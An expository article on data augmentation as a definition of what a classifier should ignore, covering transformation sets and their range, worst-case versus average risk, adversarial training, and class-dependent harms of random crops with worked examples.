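# Data augmentation as a definition of invariance: choosing the transformations, setting their range, and the robustness that results

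## What data augmentation tells a model to ignore

Data augmentation is a technique in machine learning that trains a model on altered copies of its examples as well as on the examples themselves. An engineer takes a photograph labelled "parrot", tilts it by ten degrees and adds the tilted version to the training data, still labelled "parrot". The idea is fairly old: Chen, Dobriban and Lee (2019), in *A Group-Theoretic Framework for Data Augmentation*, trace it back at least to 1992, when Baird built a generator that took an image and computed a degraded version of it. (Bayesian statisticians use the same name for something unrelated, the introduction of auxiliary variables to help compute a posterior distribution.)

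Most people use data augmentation because it raises accuracy, especially when examples are scarce. Anyone who alters an image but keeps its label is also claiming that the alteration should not affect the answer. Augmentation therefore defines what the model should ignore, and that definition can be wrong for the task.

### A classifier and its loss

An image classifier is a function that takes an image and returns one class from a fixed list. The image is stored as an array of numbers, which give the red, green and blue values of each pixel. Each image in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, is 32 by 32 pixels, or 3,072 numbers. We write $x$ for the array, $y$ for its label and $\theta$ for the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its output for each input.

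Training needs a measure of error, called the loss $L(\theta, x, y)$. Classifiers usually use cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the label $y$. A model that gives the right class a probability of 90% has a loss of about 0.1, and the loss grows without limit as that probability falls towards zero. The expected loss over the whole distribution of images and labels is called the risk. Computing it would require all the images, so training instead lowers the average loss over the available examples. At each step, the training program draws a small batch of examples, computes the direction in which their loss rises fastest, and moves the parameters a little in the opposite direction.

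This procedure does not specify what the model does with images that differ from its examples. The model's architecture partly determines that. Convolutional networks apply the same small filters at every position in an image, so when an object shifts, their internal patterns shift in roughly the same way. Chen and colleagues point out that these networks have no such built-in behaviour for rotations. An engineer who wants a model to ignore rotations can design a new architecture or, much more easily, rotate the training images.

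### One picture, one label

An engineer might crop the photograph of the parrot so that part of the tail is missing, rotate it, or change its colours. Albumentations' *What Is Image Augmentation?*, the documentation of a software library for such transformations, even includes a greyscale parrot and a purple one. No colour camera would record the greyscale copy and no lighting would produce the purple one, yet people recognise a parrot in both. A transformed image must therefore still fit its label, but it doesn't have to be realistic.

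The training program can generate the copies as it runs instead of storing them. Each time an image comes up in a batch, the program applies a random transformation and updates the parameters on the result, so over many passes the model trains on many versions of the same parrot. Chen and colleagues ran a small experiment on CIFAR-10, flipping images left to right half of the time and cropping them at random. Over fifteen repetitions, the models trained with augmentation reached higher test accuracy than the model trained without it, and the benefit was larger when the models trained on only half of the data.

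*Adaptive Canonicalization with Application to Invariant Anisotropic Geometric Networks* (2025) describes augmentation as a change to the data distribution, not to the model. For example, if every rectangle in a data set lies parallel to the image's edges, random rotation produces a data set with rectangles at all angles. The model trains on more examples, but nothing forces it to treat them all alike. *SEIS* (2026) introduces a score for how invariant a network's internal representations are. The deepest layer of a classifier scored about 0.41 when trained with affine augmentation (which includes rotations and shifts) and about 0.28 when trained without it. Augmentation made the network more invariant, but the size of the effect has to be measured for each model.

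### The transformation set and its radius

The *transformation set* is the collection of changes to an input that training treats as leaving the correct output unchanged. Its *radius*, or range, is the size of the largest change in it, and a set that mixes several kinds of change has a radius for each kind. For example, *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017) used a set containing every combination of a rotation of at most 30 degrees and a shift of at most about 10% of the image's size in each direction, which is 3 pixels on CIFAR-10. An angle, a horizontal shift and a vertical shift specify each transformation in this set.

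Write $\mathcal{G}$ for the set, $g$ for one transformation in it and $gx$ for the transformed input. A model $f$ is *invariant* to $\mathcal{G}$ if

$$f(gx) = f(x) \quad \text{for every } g \text{ in } \mathcal{G} \text{ and every input } x,$$

which is the definition that Bouyahia, LeBlanc and Marchand (2026), in *The geometry of invariant learning*, give. Invariance differs from equivariance, where the output changes in step with the input: when a photograph shifts ten pixels to the left, an equivariant detector also shifts the box it draws around the parrot ten pixels to the left.

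Much of the theory assumes that $\mathcal{G}$ is a group, meaning that applying any two of its transformations in succession gives another transformation in the set, and that each one has an inverse. The set of all rotations is a group, but the set of rotations of up to 30 degrees is not, because two turns of 20 degrees make one of 40. The assumption makes proofs easier, but many tasks need a limited radius, which the full group of rotations does not allow. Bouyahia and colleagues, who work with groups but say that their results extend beyond them, give the standard example that rotation can turn a handwritten 6 into something close to a 9.

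The 6 that becomes a 9 shows that a label can stop fitting, and saying when it does takes two more definitions. The *true label* of an input is the label that careful human judges would give it, including inputs that look nothing like the training data. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, write it as a function $\mathcal{O}$, the "labeling oracle", which maps any image to its class, or to a garbage class $\bot$ if people could not assign it to any. The *label-preserving radius* of an input is the largest range within which no transformation changes its true label. For changes to an image's pixels, Tramèr and colleagues define the point at which that range ends:

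$$\varepsilon^*(x) = \min \{\, \|\Delta\| : \mathcal{O}(x + \Delta) \notin \{y, \bot\} \,\}.$$

$\varepsilon^*(x)$ is the size of the smallest change that turns $x$ into a clear example of a different class. Changes that only make the image unreadable don't count. Treating an unreadable digit as having lost its label would give a smaller radius.

Each input has its own label-preserving radius. A 6 stops being a 6 before it has been rotated 180 degrees, while a 0 rotated 180 degrees is still a 0. But the radius of a transformation set is usually one number for a whole data set, so it can be too large for some images and smaller than necessary for others. Some theoretical work sets this difficulty aside. *An Analysis of Causal Effect Estimation using Outcome Invariant Data Augmentation* (2025), for instance, covers only transformations that leave the outcome unchanged.

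### The average and the worst case

Given a transformation set, there are two natural ways to score a model on it. The *augmented risk* is the model's expected loss when transformations come at random from the set:

$$R_{\text{aug}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \, \mathbb{E}_{g \sim Q} \left[ L(\theta, gx, y) \right].$$

Here $Q$ is a probability distribution over $\mathcal{G}$, for example one that makes every angle between −30 and 30 degrees equally likely. The formula averages the loss over the transformed versions of each image, and then averages over images. Chen and colleagues show that the training loop that applies a random transformation to each image lowers this kind of average, computed over the training examples. The choice of $Q$ matters as well as the choice of $\mathcal{G}$. *Automatic Data Augmentation via Invariance-Constrained Learning* (2022) warns that a poor distribution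 can introduce biases that outweigh the benefit.

The *worst-case risk* replaces the average over transformations with a maximum:

$$R_{\text{worst}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{g \in \mathcal{G}} L(\theta, gx, y) \right].$$

For each image it counts only the transformation that does the most damage, and then averages over images.

The worst-case risk can be much higher than the augmented risk, and it is never lower. Suppose that a model has a loss of 0.1 on the parrot at nine out of ten allowed angles and a loss of 4.1 at the tenth, where it gives "parrot" a probability below 2%. The average loss is 0.5, but the maximum is 4.1. If a model's worst-case risk is very low, no transformation left in the set is damaging. The worst-case risk is harder to compute, because finding the maximum requires a search, whereas a few random draws give an unbiased estimate of the average. Engstrom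 and colleagues could search a grid of 31 angles, 5 horizontal shifts and 5 vertical shifts, or 775 combinations per image. Training can use random draws to reduce the average loss, or the most damaging transformation found to reduce the maximum.

Both formulas compare the model's output on $gx$ with $y$, the label of the original image. If $g$ has changed the true label, both count the right answer as an error. *Learning Instance-Specific Augmentations by Capturing Local Invariances* (2022) gives this problem its own term in the difference between the true risk and the augmented training risk. The term compares the loss under the original labels with the loss under the labels the transformed inputs should have. It is zero if the transformation leaves the input unchanged, but is generally nonzero if the transformation destroys information about the label.

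### A ball of pixel changes is also a transformation set

An *adversarial perturbation* is a bounded change to an input that someone has searched for because it makes the model err. In the best-known example, which the survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reproduces, an unnoticeable change to a photograph of a panda leads a classifier to label it "gibbon". The image comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, who computed the change from the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels:

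$$x' = x + \varepsilon \, \text{sign}\left( \nabla_x L(\theta, x, y) \right).$$

Every colour value in the image moves up or down by the same small amount $\varepsilon$, in whichever direction raises the loss. For the panda image, $\varepsilon$ was 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. Such small changes can have a large effect because they add up. For a linear model with $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$, Goodfellow and colleagues calculate that the output shifts by $\varepsilon m n$, so the shift grows with the number of pixels even though no colour value moves by more than $\varepsilon$.

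The number $\varepsilon$ is the *pixel perturbation bound*, the largest change allowed, where a norm measures the size of the change. The usual norm, written $\|\delta\|_\infty$, is the largest change to any one value. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so with a bound of 8/255 each value can change by up to 8 steps up or down. The images within the bound form a "ball" around $x$, which under this norm is shaped like a cube.

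*Adversarial training* is training on the most damaging perturbations that can be found within the bound. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, state it as a problem with two layers:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \right].$$

The inner optimization searches for the perturbation $\delta$ that most increases the current model's loss, and the outer optimization adjusts the parameters to reduce that loss. A grid search is infeasible because a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and with a bound of 8/255 most of them can take 17 settings each. The search instead follows the gradient for a number of steps, moving back within the bound whenever a step exceeds it. This usually finds a damaging perturbation but does not prove that no worse one exists.

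Let $g_\delta$ be the transformation that adds $\delta$ to an image, and let $\mathcal{G}$ contain $g_\delta$ for every $\delta$ within the bound. Then $\mathcal{G}$ is a transformation set with radius $\varepsilon$, and putting it into the worst-case risk gives the expectation that Mądry and colleagues minimise. Adversarial training thus assumes that every image in the ball has the same true label as the image at its centre, just as rotating a photo of a parrot assumes that the label is still correct after the rotation. Goodfellow and colleagues describe the procedure as using a "heuristic labeler" that copies labels from nearby points.

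Not everyone would group ordinary augmentation with small pixel perturbations. Goodfellow and colleagues note that ordinary augmentation uses changes that people expect to meet in the test set, while adversarial perturbations are unlikely to occur naturally. Chen and colleagues call training on noise "fundamentally different" from what they study, because adding noise cannot leave the distribution of images exactly as it was. Both points are correct, but they concern how often the altered images occur. We can still check whether a limit on pixel changes preserves the label, just as we can for a limit on rotation angle. However, one limit cannot be converted into the other, because a rotation that a person barely notices can be a very large change when measured pixel by pixel, as Engstrom and colleagues point out.

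### Two opposite errors

A model shows *excessive sensitivity* when its output changes even though the true label does not. Engstrom and colleagues measured this with their rotations and shifts, which they kept small so that a person would still see the images as similar to the originals. A standard CIFAR-10 classifier correctly labeled 93% of the unmodified test images. Its accuracy fell to 3% when they searched the grid for the most damaging transformation of each image.

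*Excessive invariance* is the reverse: the output stays the same although the true label changes. Tramèr and colleagues altered 20 pixels in an image of a handwritten 3 so that it became a 5, and models trained to withstand changes of that kind still answered 3. (They used human labellers to check whether images altered in this way had really changed class.)

Most research on robustness tests for excessive sensitivity. Its usual score, the worst-case risk, cannot detect excessive invariance because it keeps the label of the original image. If a 3 is altered until it becomes a 5, a model that still outputs 3 is scored as correct. When the training radius is well below an image's label-preserving radius, training leaves out harmless changes to which the model may still react. A training radius above that limit encourages the model to ignore changes that alter the correct label.

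Augmentation therefore has four steps. The designer first decides which kinds of change should leave the label alone, then sets their range using what is known about how much an image can change before its true label does. Both decisions are about the task, and people can examine them before any model exists. The third step is training, which lowers either the augmented risk or the worst-case risk over the chosen set of changes. The last step is testing, which needs both images whose true label has changed and images whose label has not, with people to judge which is which. A test that reuses the training set's transformations and copied labels would repeat any mistake in the range and count the resulting errors as correct.

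## What a transformation set says, and what it leaves out

An augmentation pipeline is usually a few lines of code. One line might rotate every photograph by a random angle between −15 and 15 degrees. Using that line implies that these rotations don't change the correct label for any class in the data set, but the code doesn't record whether anyone looked at the rotated pictures.

The line contains three choices. Rotation is the kind of change, 15 degrees is how far it goes, and "random" does not specify how often each angle comes up. If the angle is drawn uniformly between -15 and 15 degrees, the average squared angle is 75. *An Analysis of Causal Effect Estimation using Outcome Invariant Data Augmentation* reports an experiment on coloured digits that drew the size of each change from Beta(2,2), which favours the middle of the range. Stretched over the same 30 degrees, that distribution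 has an average squared angle of 45. If the program draws uniformly but rotates only half of the images, the figure is 37.5. All three cases have a radius of 15 degrees and the same worst-case risk, but their augmented risks differ.

### Orbits and averages

Chen and colleagues explain the benefit of augmentation with group theory. The *orbit* of an image is the set of all images that the transformations in a group can make from it. Under the group of all rotations, the parrot's orbit is the parrot at every angle. Under left–right flips it has two members, the photograph and its mirror image. Take any quantity $f$ that depends on an image, such as the model's loss on it. The orbit average is

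$$\bar f(x) = \mathbb{E}_{g \sim Q}\, f(gx),$$

and if $Q$ is uniform over the group, $\bar f$ has the same value for every image in an orbit.

The theory starts from *exact invariance*, which means that the transformed data have the same distribution as the original data. For labeled images, when the transformation alters only the image, this means that transformed images keep their labels and occur as often as the originals. An upside-down photograph of a parrot meets the first condition but not the second, because people rarely hold their cameras upside down. Augmentation requires only the first condition, but the cleanest theorems assume both.

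Under exact invariance the variance of $f$ splits into two parts:

$$\operatorname{Var} f(X) = \operatorname{Var} \bar f(X) + \mathbb{E}_X \operatorname{Var}_{g} f(gX).$$

The last term is the variation within orbits, and averaging removes it. Suppose a data source produces two photographs and their mirror images, all four equally often. The model's loss is 1 on the first photograph and 3 on its mirror image, and 5 on the second and 7 on its mirror image. The mean loss is 4 and the variance is 5. The orbit averages are 2 and 6, which have the same mean but a variance of 4.

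Lower variance helps because the average loss over a training sample differs from the true risk by a random amount. Averaging over orbits keeps the mean of the losses the same and reduces their scatter. The same holds for the gradient that training follows. Chen and colleagues show that the gain depends on how much the gradient varies along an orbit, so augmentation gains nothing if the gradient is already constant there. They found a very large gain in one favourable case, where the symmetry was more perfect than any in photographs. For a two-layer network with random Gaussian inputs, using every circular shift of the input as the group, the relative efficiency of augmented training grew as about half the number of inputs to the network.

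With *approximate invariance*, the transformed data only resemble the original data, so the orbit average can have the wrong mean. Suppose the four images above keep the same losses, but the mirror images never occur in reality, perhaps because the photographs contain text. The real losses are then 1 and 5, with mean 3 and variance 4. The orbit averages are still 2 and 6, so augmentation has raised the mean by 1 without reducing the variance. Chen and colleagues bound this bias by a Wasserstein distance, the average distance one would have to move the values of one distribution to turn it into the other. They conclude that augmentation helps only if the variance it removes outweighs the bias it adds.

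### Sets that are not groups

Like rotations with a limited range, many common augmentations don't form groups. A crop has no inverse because it discards the pixels outside the frame. Blurring an image again doesn't undo the first blur.

Chen and colleagues point out that the variance formula still holds in such cases, as long as the transformed data have the original distribution. However, the transformations may no longer sort images into separate orbits, with each image in exactly one, as a full group does. With rotations of up to 30 degrees in either direction, a parrot at 0 degrees and a parrot at 40 degrees can both be rotated to 20 degrees, but neither can be rotated to the other's angle, so the three images cannot be sorted into separate orbits. The average over reachable images also changes with the starting angle, so averaging no longer produces an exactly invariant function. The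 condition on the distribution is also hard to meet. For example, objects in random crops appear larger and are cut off more often than objects in whole photographs.

A limited range also conflicts with the definition of invariance, which requires $f(gx) = f(x)$ at *every* input $x$. If a model meets this condition exactly for rotations of up to 30 degrees, it must be invariant to all rotations. For example, it gives the same output for an upright 6 and a 6 rotated by 30 degrees. The rotated 6 is also an input, so the output must be the same at 60 degrees, and after six such steps the image is close to a 9. Exact invariance to tiny pixel changes would likewise require the same output for every image, since a long enough chain of tiny changes connects any two images.

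A limited range therefore only makes sense relative to a starting point. The engineer's claim is about digits tilted from the angle at which people write them. If someone saves rotated copies to disk and a colleague later runs those copies through the same pipeline, the real range is 60 degrees, although both would report 30.

Practitioners also often chain transformations deliberately. In *A Kernel Theory of Modern Data Augmentation*, Dao, Gu and colleagues (2019) model these chains as a random process that applies one transformation after another and, with some probability at each step, discards the result and returns to an original example. Frequent returns keep the augmented data close to the originals. As the rate of transformation rises, the data become more distorted, even if each step is mild.

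### Augmentation as a penalty

Averaging describes what augmentation does to the data. We can also work out what it does to the model, and linear regression is the easiest place to start. The model predicts $w \cdot x$, a weighted sum of the inputs, and its loss is the squared error. Add random noise $\delta$ to the input, with mean zero and variance $s^2$, independently for each coordinate. The expected loss is

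$$\mathbb{E}\left[(w \cdot (x + \delta) - y)^2\right] = (w \cdot x - y)^2 + 2 (w \cdot x - y)\, \mathbb{E}[w \cdot \delta] + \mathbb{E}\left[(w \cdot \delta)^2\right].$$

The middle term is zero because the noise has mean zero, and the last term equals $s^2 \|w\|^2$. Training on noisy copies is therefore the same as training on the clean data with a penalty on large weights. For $w = (3, 4)$ and $s = 0.1$, the penalty is $0.01 \times 25 = 0.25$. Dao and colleagues credit the general idea that input noise regularises a model to earlier work, including a 1995 paper by Bishop.

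Augmentation penalises a model's sensitivity only to the changes its transformations make. The noise in the example above goes in every direction. If it instead had variance $s^2$ along only one direction $v$ of length 1, the penalty would be $s^2 (w \cdot v)^2$. For the same weights, this is 0.25 along $v = (0.6, 0.8)$ and zero along $v = (0.8, -0.6)$, because the model's output doesn't change along the second direction.

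Rotation works similarly, at least for small angles. Let $h(\alpha)$ be the model's output on an image rotated by $\alpha$ degrees, and let the model fit the unrotated image, so that $h(0) = y$. For small angles the output is approximately $y + \alpha h'(0)$, where $h'(0)$ is its rate of change per degree. If training draws the angle uniformly between $-r$ and $r$, the expected squared error is about

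$$h'(0)^2 \cdot \frac{1}{2r} \int_{-r}^{r} \alpha^2 \, d\alpha = \frac{r^2}{3}\, h'(0)^2.$$

A model whose output changes by 0.02 per degree has a penalty of about 0.013 at a range of 10 degrees and about 0.053 at 20, so doubling the range quadruples the penalty. The penalty also depends on how often each angle is drawn, because $r^2/3$ is the average squared angle. Under the Beta(2,2) draw, that average becomes $r^2/5$, which makes the penalty 40% smaller over the same range. If the model does not fit the image, the expansion has a further term that multiplies the remaining error by the curvature of $h$.

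The approximation fails when $h$ is no longer roughly linear over the range. Suppose the error at angle $\alpha$ is exactly $\sin \alpha$, with the angle in radians. For a range of 30 degrees, the formula predicts an average squared error of 0.091, and the true value is 0.087. For 90 degrees, it predicts 0.82, but the true value is 0.50. For 180 degrees, it predicts 3.29, but the true value is still 0.50. The formula can also underestimate the penalty. If the slope at zero is zero but the curve bends, the penalty grows with the fourth power of the range, so doubling the range multiplies it by 16.

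For images, the straight-line region can be small. In a picture 32 pixels wide, rotating by less than 4 degrees moves a point at the middle of one edge by a whole pixel, which is enough to shift a thin line completely off its old position. A flip has no small version, so there is no slope to penalise and only the averaging account applies.

Dao and colleagues bring the two accounts together for kernel classifiers. Such a model first converts each input into a fixed list of features $\phi(x)$ and then takes a weighted sum $w \cdot \phi(x)$. If the transformations change the features only slightly, the augmented loss on one example is approximately

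$$L(w \cdot \bar\phi(x), y) + \tfrac{1}{2} L'' \cdot \operatorname{Var}_{g}\left( w \cdot \phi(gx) \right),$$

where $\bar\phi(x)$ is the average of the features over all transformed versions of $x$, and $L''$ is the second derivative of the loss with respect to the model's output. The model trains on averaged features and pays for any variation in its output across the transformed copies. With squared loss and the raw inputs as features, the variance term is the $s^2\|w\|^2$ derived above.

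For squared and logistic loss, the variance term doesn't involve the label. It therefore pushes the model towards giving the same output for all transformed copies of an example, even when the transformation changes the true label.

Dao and colleagues tested the approximation on MNIST (a collection of handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10, with rotation, crops and blur. The version with both terms came closest to real augmented training. On MNIST, its test predictions disagreed with those of the fully augmented model 6 to 9 times less often than predictions from the variance term alone. The researchers also trained LeNet, a small neural network, with rotation, and replaced the transformed copies with their average at different depths. Making the approximation at the first layer amounts to tangent propagation, a method from 1992 that penalises slopes like $h'(0)$ directly. Its accuracy was very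 poor, similar to that of no augmentation, so the slope at the pixels is evidently a poor guide to what a network gains from rotated images. Averaging at a later layer kept 92% of the accuracy gain and used 30% less computation.

### Augmentation as an intervention

Training data can tie a label to an irrelevant feature. In Colored MNIST, a version of the MNIST digits with added colour, the colour predicts the label during training, but the relation reverses in the test. An intervention that sets the colours independently of the labels would help. More data of the same kind would not, because it would contain the same misleading relation.

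*An Analysis of Causal Effect Estimation using Outcome Invariant Data Augmentation* shows when augmentation can replace an intervention. In its model, a hidden cause influences both the input $X$ and the outcome $Y$, and $Y$ equals $f(X)$ plus an error that depends on the hidden cause. Augmentation changes $X$ to $gX$ and keeps the old $Y$. If $X$ had been changed before $Y$ was generated, the outcome would have been $f(gX)$ plus the same error, which equals the old $Y$ if $f(gX) = f(X)$. The augmented data then have exactly the distribution that a "soft" intervention would have produced. Such an intervention alters how $X$ arises without fixing its value. Earlier causal accounts treated augmented examples as counterfactuals and required more knowledge, such as the full causal graph.

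A linear model with two inputs, one for shape and one for colour, shows why the direction of the change matters. Suppose the label $y$ is 1 or −1 and both inputs equal $y$ throughout training. Any weights that add up to 1 then fit perfectly. Adding noise with standard deviation $s$ to the colour input adds a penalty of $s^2 w_{\text{colour}}^2$, so the best weights become 1 for shape and 0 for colour, and the model is still right every time if the colours reverse in the test. Equal noise on both inputs gives weights of about one half each, so the two contributions cancel when the colours reverse. A transformation that alters neither input adds no penalty, and the model may still rely entirely on colour.

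The paper proves a general version for linear models with Gaussian variables and unlimited data. Augmentation never increases the error due to the hidden cause, and it reduces that error only if it acts on features tied to that cause. In an experiment with a real optical device, two LEDs disturbed both the camera image and the voltage that the model had to predict from it. Adding noise to the images brought the estimated effect closer to the true one. The guarantee that augmentation does no harm assumes that the outcome is invariant to the transformation. An engineer who is unsure of the range is unsure whether this assumption holds, so the guarantee doesn't justify augmenting generously.

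### A bound with three terms

Bouyahia and colleagues bring the costs and benefits into one inequality. It limits the *generalisation gap*, the difference between a model's expected loss on real data and its loss on the augmented training set:

$$|\text{gap}| \le R \left( \sqrt{2 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\mathcal{D} \,\|\, \mathcal{D}_{\text{aug}})} + \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{m} I(S; \theta)} + \tfrac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{E} \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{n} I_i(E; \theta)} \right).$$

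$R$ measures how widely the loss can vary. The first term is the distribution shift, a measure of how far the augmented data $\mathcal{D}_{\text{aug}}$ depart from the real data $\mathcal{D}$. The second term depends on how much information the trained parameters $\theta$ contain about the $m$ training examples $S$, and it is large if the model has memorised them. The last term depends on how much information $\theta$ contains about the particular transformations $E$ drawn during training, and it shrinks as the number of draws per example, $n$, increases.

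The range affects all three. Bouyahia and colleagues measure it by a *group diameter*, which is the average distance that the transformations move an input, taken for the input with the largest average. Unlike the radius, the diameter depends on how often each transformation is applied. If the program leaves half of the images unchanged, the diameter halves but the radius stays the same. A small diameter keeps the augmented data realistic but does little to prevent memorisation. Increasing it makes memorisation harder, but also increases the shift and the dependence on the particular draws.

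They work out every term for one simple problem, estimating the mean of Gaussian data, with Gaussian noise as the augmentation. In one dimension, noise with a tenth of the data's variance gives a shift term of about $0.07R$, and noise with the same variance as the data gives $0.44R$. As the noise grows further, the shift term increases without limit while the memorisation term falls to zero.

These numbers don't apply to photographs. The shift term in the Gaussian example grows with the square root of the number of dimensions, so for 3,072 inputs, the size of a CIFAR-10 image, even the weaker noise gives about $3.7R$. The loss in the example is at most $2R$, so the gap can't exceed $2R$ either, and the bound is true but uninformative. The bound explains why a moderate range can be better than either extreme, but an engineer can't use it to choose between 15 degrees and 20. A small gap also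 doesn't guarantee a good model, since the loss may be high on both the training data and the real data.

Consequently, if a pipeline leaves an image unchanged with probability $p$, the divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ cannot exceed $\log(1/p)$, however extreme the other transformations are. Keeping half of the images unaltered limits the shift term to $1.18R$, but it does not correct any wrong labels on the altered images.

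### Writing the pipeline out in sentences

This mathematics cannot establish that a label is still correct after a transformation. A person has to judge that, and a sentence is much easier to judge than a line of code. The first step is therefore to go through the pipeline, including default settings that nobody chose deliberately, and write down in a sentence for each line what changes, the most it can change, how often it changes, and which answer should stay the same. The second step is to apply the largest changes to a few images from each class, first one at a time and then all together, and show people the results without the labels.

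A hypothetical pipeline for naming bird species from photographs crops each picture to a random rectangle of the same proportions, enlarges the crop to full size, flips half of the pictures left to right, and shifts the hue of each one. The sentences might read as follows.

| Line in the pipeline | Sentence |
|---|---|
| Crop with sides between 50% and 100% of the original | The species is the same, and still recognisable, after a photograph loses up to three quarters of its area and the rest doubles in width and height. |
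| Left–right flip, probability one half | The species is the same in a mirror image, and half of the training pictures are mirror images. |
| Hue shift of up to 20 degrees on the colour wheel | The species is the same after every colour moves by up to a third of the way from red to yellow. |

The sentence about crops is the doubtful one. A crop half as wide as the photograph always contains its centre, so a bird in the middle survives at least in part. A bird that occupies only the leftmost fifth disappears from at least 60% of such crops if their positions are uniformly random. Training then pairs a picture of leaves with the name of a species, which unintentionally encourages the model to ignore whether a bird is present and to identify the species by its surroundings. Enlarging the crops also treats apparent size as irrelevant, which would be wrong for a system that grades fruit by size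 from a fixed camera. The frequency of small crops needs checking too, because it depends on how the code chooses their size. If the code draws the side length uniformly, 41% of crops keep less than half of the area, but if it draws the area uniformly, only a third do.

A left–right flip preserves the label of a bird photo, but not that of a road sign telling drivers to turn left. Dao and colleagues single out flips as a bad transformation for handwritten digits. Transformations that look harmless individually can also combine into one that nobody listed. A left–right flip followed by a top–bottom flip is a 180-degree rotation, so a digit pipeline with both flips treats a 6 and a 9 as the same digit, even though it lists no rotations.

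Suppose two species differ visibly only in bill colour, one pure red and the other pure yellow, which are 60 degrees apart on the colour wheel. Hue shifts of up to 20 degrees bring the two colours closer together but leave a gap. At 30 degrees they meet at orange, and the classes begin to overlap. Even at 20 degrees, training penalises the model for reacting to colour, which may be the only feature it can use to tell the species apart. The same hue shifts would suit a task in which colour differences come from the lighting.

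The list of sentences should also include the changes that the pipeline doesn't make. This one contains no blur, no change of brightness and no view of the bird from behind. Training on it does not directly constrain the model's response to any of these, just as noise along one direction did not affect the weights in the other. Someone who reads the code later also can't tell why a transformation is absent. The engineer may have left out top–bottom flips of digits because they change the label, and changes of brightness by oversight. The same is true when software learns the transformations from data. With a written note, such as "brightness should not matter, but we have not trained for it", whoever tests the model knows to vary the brightness and expect the same answer.

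## What happens when the range is too narrow or too wide

In a hypothetical data set, half the digits are upright 6s and half are upright 9s, in a typeface where a 9 is exactly a 6 turned by 180 degrees. A training program rotates each digit by an angle drawn uniformly between $-r$ and $r$ degrees and keeps the label. The classes start to overlap at $r = 90$, rather than at $r = 180$, when a 6 can turn all the way into an upright 9, because the program rotates the 9s as well.

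A 9 looks like a 6 rotated by 180 degrees, so we can give the upright 6 an orientation of 0 degrees and the upright 9 an orientation of 180. If training images are rotated by up to $r$ degrees in either direction, the 6s have orientations from $-r$ to $r$, and the 9s from $180 - r$ to $180 + r$. The two ranges meet at $r = 90$. Beyond that they overlap, and the same image can appear in training both as a 6 and as a 9.

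At $r = 120$, the 6s run from −120 to 120 degrees and the 9s from 60 to 300. They share the orientations from 60 to 120 and, on the other side of the circle, from 240 to 300. That makes 120 of the 240 degrees that each class covers, so half of the augmented 6s lie in the overlap, and so do half of the augmented 9s. Both labels are equally common there, and no classifier can do better than guess. The lowest possible error on the augmented digits is therefore 25%. For any $r$ from 90 to 180 degrees it is

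$$1 - \frac{90}{r},$$

which gives 10% at 100 degrees and 50% at 180.

The upright digits stay outside the overlap for every $r$ below 180, so a classifier can score 100% on a test set of upright digits whether the range is 30 degrees or 120. High clean accuracy (accuracy on unmodified test images) therefore doesn't rule out a range that is much too wide.

Too wide a rotation range harms predictions on tilted digits. People see a 6 rotated by 110 degrees as a 9 tilted by 70, so the label-preserving radius is 90 degrees. If the range extends to $r = 120$ degrees and each image keeps its original label, a model that always picks the nearer upright digit agrees with people but has a measured error of 25%. With equal numbers of 6s and 9s, a model that answers "6" whenever the image could be either digit has the same error, even though it misreads a 9 tilted by 70 degrees. If 6s make up 60% of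 the data, the second model's error falls to 20%, while the first model's stays at 25%.

A range that is slightly too wide raises the worst-case risk much more than the average risk. At $r = 91$ the lowest possible average error is about 1%. But a search for the worst rotation can move any digit into the overlap, where a classifier has to choose one of the two answers, so it fails on every digit of the other class. The lowest possible worst-case error jumps from zero to 50%, the same as for a model that always answers "6".

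A rotation range of 30 degrees avoids all this, but training then includes no 6 tilted by 60 degrees. Such a digit is still a 6, and the model may be too sensitive to rotations that large.

### Random crops and the classes they harm

ImageNet contains more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Programs that train models on it usually crop the photographs at random, and by default a crop may keep as little as 8% of a photograph's area. Lowering this minimum widens the range, and raising it to 100% essentially turns cropping off.

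Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun (2022), in *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent*, lowered the minimum crop size from 100% to 8% of the image and trained ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, 20 times at each setting. Average accuracy rose as the crops became more severe, but accuracy on the class "academic gown" fell from 62% to 40%, and on "barn spider" from 68% to 46%.

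The harm can carry over to other tasks. Balestriero and colleagues froze networks trained on ImageNet and trained only a new final layer to recognise the 10,000 species in the iNaturalist dataset. Cropping during the original training reduced accuracy on one species from 70% to 30%. Someone who downloads a trained network can therefore get lower accuracy on their own classes because of a range someone else chose for different ones.

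One cause is that some classes keep their label under stronger transformations than others. When Balestriero and colleagues gave cropped photographs to six trained networks, average accuracy began to fall only when the crops kept less than about 30% of the image. For some classes 8% was enough, while for others accuracy began to fall at around 50%. The test used networks in place of human judges, and a person might need more or less of the image to recognize the class.

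Wrong labels cannot fully explain this, though, because the researchers found the same pattern when they varied weight decay, which penalizes large weights and does not alter the images. Both techniques restrain the model, and the amount of restraint that suits most classes may not suit all of them. ResNet-50 reached 77.1% accuracy with the usual 8% limit. Picking the best limit for each class after the fact, from separately trained models, would have given 79.4%, so using a single limit for all classes may lower accuracy by up to about two percentage points.

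*The Effects of Mixed Sample Data Augmentation are Class Dependent* (2023) later found that methods that combine two training images into one also have class-dependent effects. A class can also fall behind without losing accuracy, if the other classes gain more. *Understanding and Reducing the Class-Dependent Effects of Data Augmentation with A Two-Player Game Approach* (2024) therefore measures how much augmentation widens the range of accuracies across classes.

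### Better labels shrink the problem

ImageNet gives each photo one label, even if it shows several things. A photo of a graduate may show both an academic gown and a mortarboard, but the label names only one. A model that answers with the other is marked wrong, although a person would accept its answer.

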